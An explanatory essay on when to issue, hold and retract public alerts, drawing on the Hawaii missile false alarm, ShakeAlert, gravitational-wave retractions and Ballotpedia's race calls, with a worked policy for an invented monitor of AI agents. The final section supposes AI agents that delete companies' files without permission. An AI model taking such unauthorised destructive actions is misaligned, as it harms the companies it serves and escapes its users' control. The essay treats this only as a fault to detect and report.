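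**Human approval** depends on what the approver knows and how long they have to decide. WEIS Radio's *Hawaii employee who sent alert ‘claimed to believe threat’ was real* reports that the officer was asked, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" Such a question can catch an accidental click, but someone who believes a missile is coming will answer yes. A second person who has seen only the same screen may well agree, so the approver should check something different, such as a direct line to the original source.

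When there is no time for approval, people can still check an alert after it goes out. USGS staff do this around the clock for ShakeAlert, which is why the false warning lasted only minutes. Checking afterwards suits earthquake warnings because most people will only take cover for a minute, but it would not suit an announcement that prompted an evacuation.

**A fixed holding period** gives contrary evidence time to arrive. Suppose each hour of delay in a true case does harm c, and a hold of h hours would expose a fraction q of the false declarations in time to stop them. With p as the probability that the condition is true and F as the harm of a false declaration, the hold is worthwhile when

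(1 − p)qF > pch.

The left side is the harm the hold prevents, and the right side is the harm it causes. A newspaper loses little by holding an automated earthquake story for ten minutes, since people nearby already know whether the ground shook, but an earthquake warning held that long loses nearly all its value.

The main advantage of fixing the period in advance is that nobody can shorten it in response to a rival's publication. The drawback is that the period cannot be adjusted to suit the case. A written exception for physical danger deals with the worst of this problem, provided the policy defines the exception narrowly and names the person who can use it.

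### Withdrawing a declaration

Prompt corrections work better, so an organisation should write the correction in advance. Doing so also forces it to find out who has to authorise a correction and which systems can send it. The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) waited for authorisation from the federal alert system before it sent the 8:45 correction. Organisations should use drills to find such obstacles before an emergency.

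The message should begin with the fact that people need in order to act. Hawaii's correction came late, but it opened with the words "False Alarm" and stated that there was no missile threat. In a message quoted by 2 News Nevada (2025), the USGS cancelled the Nevada alerts, stated that there had been no earthquake, and added that it was still looking into the cause. Waiting for an explanation would have prolonged the false alarm.

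A withdrawn declaration should stay on the record. The USGS removed the Nevada earthquake report from its web pages, which stops new readers from believing it but leaves anyone following an old link without an explanation. The gravitational-wave teams keep retracted alerts in their public list and mark them in red, as *LIGO/Virgo/KAGRA Public Alerts* explains. Since 2019 they have also given retractions their own message type, so that a telescope's software can recognise a retraction and stop the observation. A similar message type for earthquake reports could have helped Quakebot.

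Organisations that repeat other people's declarations need a rule for when the original changes. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, names a winner for president, Congress or governor only when Decision Desk HQ and The New York Times have both called the race for the same candidate. According to *How we decide when to call an election*, Ballotpedia will "uncall" a race if an outlet it relied on reverses its call, until the race meets its criteria again. If a candidate formally requests a recount or files a lawsuit that could change the result, Ballotpedia leaves the call in place but adds a note that the outcome is pending.

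Ballotpedia's rule is easy to apply because nobody has to judge whether the outlet was right to reverse its call. It also separates a call that has lost its basis from one that has only been challenged, so readers know which kind of doubt applies. But if one outlet hastily reversed a correct call, Ballotpedia would remove it, and two outlets that relied on the same faulty count could both be wrong. The first problem does less harm, since Ballotpedia can restore the call.

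In 2018 the FCC also began requiring broadcasters and other participants in the alert system to notify it within 24 hours of learning that they had sent a false alert, according to NPSTC's *FCC Seeks to Improve Reliability of Emergency Alerts*. These notices give the regulator a record of failures to learn from, but they don't help people who are sheltering because of a false missile alert.

### A complete policy for an invented monitor

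An independent organisation watches for AI agents that delete companies' files without permission. It opens a case whenever a company complains about a product, which happens about 1,000 times a year. The agent is at fault in ten of those cases. The others result from user mistakes, attacks or other software. The organisation has agreed on the following estimates of harm, where one unit is the harm from warning the public about a real fault an hour late.

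| Outcome | Harm in units |
|---|---|
| Public warning delayed by an hour in a true case | 1 |
| False public declaration, even if promptly retracted | 400 |
| Leaving a false declaration in place | 300 more |
| Retracting a true declaration | 100 |
| Mistaken confidential referral | 5 |
| Failure to refer a true case | 45 |

The organisation refers a case confidentially to the regulator and the developer when the probability of a fault reaches 5/(5 + 45), or 10%.

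A round of tests takes four hours, so waiting for one does 4 units of harm in a true case. If the tests were conclusive, the organisation should declare without waiting for them only when the probability of a true case is at least about 99% (400/(400 + 4)). Real tests are less conclusive, which would justify a slightly lower threshold, but the organisation keeps 99% because its probabilities are also uncertain.

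**Sequential rule.** Each case starts at odds of 1 to 99, and every new result multiplies them by its likelihood ratio.

| Evidence | Chance if the agent is at fault | Chance if it is not | Multiplier if found | Multiplier if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unconnected company reports the same problem | 60% | 4% | 15 | 0.42 |
| A company's logs show the agent ordering the deletion | 80% | 4% | 20 | 0.21 |
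| Testers reproduce the problem | 70% | 1% | 70 | 0.30 |

Reaching 99% requires a combined ratio of 99 × 99, or 9,801. If the multipliers are right and the results are independent, at most one false case in 9,801 will reach that ratio, however often the organisation checks. With 990 false cases a year, that is at most about one false declaration a decade. A referral requires a ratio of only 11, which allows up to 90 mistaken referrals a year.

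The organisation must reproduce the problem in its own tests before making a declaration. Complaints and logs are not enough, however probable they make the problem.

**Holding period.** After the probability reaches the 99% threshold, the organisation waits an hour before making the declaration. At 99%, there is a 1% chance that the declaration is false and would do 400 units of harm, so the expected harm is 4 units. Waiting an hour does just under one unit of harm, so the hold is worthwhile if it would expose at least a quarter of the errors. During that hour, an editor who has not worked on the case reads the evidence, asks the developer for anything that contradicts it, and looks for a single cause that could explain all of it. If the probability falls below 99%, the organisation does not make the declaration. The policy covers only lost files. A fault that put lives at risk would do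 far more harm per hour, and would need its own thresholds and no hold.

**Retraction rule.** If a source withdraws its evidence or the organisation finds a fault in it, staff recalculate the probability without that evidence. They retract the declaration if the new probability is below 300/(300 + 100), or 75%. Staff draft the declaration and the retraction together, as soon as a case reaches the referral threshold. They send the retraction to everyone who received the declaration, through the same channels, within 15 minutes of deciding to retract. The original stays online with a retraction notice at the top.

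In the true case, an agent has a fault that appears only with certain settings.

| Time | Event | Probability | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | A law firm complains about deleted files | 1% | Case opened |
| 10:00 | An unconnected retailer reports the same problem | 13% | Referral |
| 11:00 | The law firm's logs show the agent ordering the deletion | 75% | None |
| 13:00 | Testers fail to reproduce the problem | 48% | None |
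| 14:00 | The retailer's logs also show the agent ordering the deletion | 95% | None |
| 17:00 | Testers reproduce it with the retailer's agent settings | 99.9% | Hold begins |
| 18:00 | The editor finds nothing to contradict it | 99.9% | Declaration |

In the warning, the organisation names the product, tells companies to switch off the agent's permission to delete files, and gives a time for the next update. It issues the warning nine hours after the first complaint. With a threshold of 90% and no requirement for a successful test, it would have done so at 15:00, three hours earlier. If that happened in all ten true cases, the lower threshold would prevent 30 units of loss a year. But it could allow about one more false declaration a year, which would add 400 units of loss.

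In the false case, two companies happen to use the same backup program, which deletes files and wrongly records the agent as responsible.

| Time | Event | Probability | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | An architect's office complains about deleted files | 1% | Case opened |
| 10:00 | An unconnected hotel chain reports the same problem | 13% | Referral |
| 11:00 | The office's logs name the agent | 75% | None |
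| 12:00 | The hotel chain's logs name the agent | 98% | None |
| 15:00 | Testers copy the office's whole set-up and reproduce the problem | Over 99.9% | Hold begins |
| 16:00 | The developer has found no fault but can't rule one out | Over 99.9% | Declaration |
| 16:50 | The maker of the backup program admits that it is to blame | 13% at most | Decision to retract |
| 17:00 | The retraction goes out through the same channels | – | Declaration withdrawn |

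The logs and the test all depended on the backup program, so staff remove them from the calculation. That leaves only the hotel chain's complaint, which puts the probability at 13%. The backup program explains that complaint too, and by then the false declaration has stood for an hour.

The limit of one false declaration a decade gave no protection here because it relied on the results being independent. The editor had looked for a common cause, but neither company had mentioned its backup software. Holding the declaration for another hour would have prevented the mistake, but delaying warnings this way would have caused losses of ten units a year.

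Testing the agent on a clean computer, with the company's settings but none of its other software, would have prevented the mistake without a longer hold. The test would not have reproduced the fault, the probability would have fallen from 98% to 95%, and the organisation would not have made a declaration. The organisation now requires this test, although it will take longer to prove a real fault that appears only when the agent runs alongside another program.
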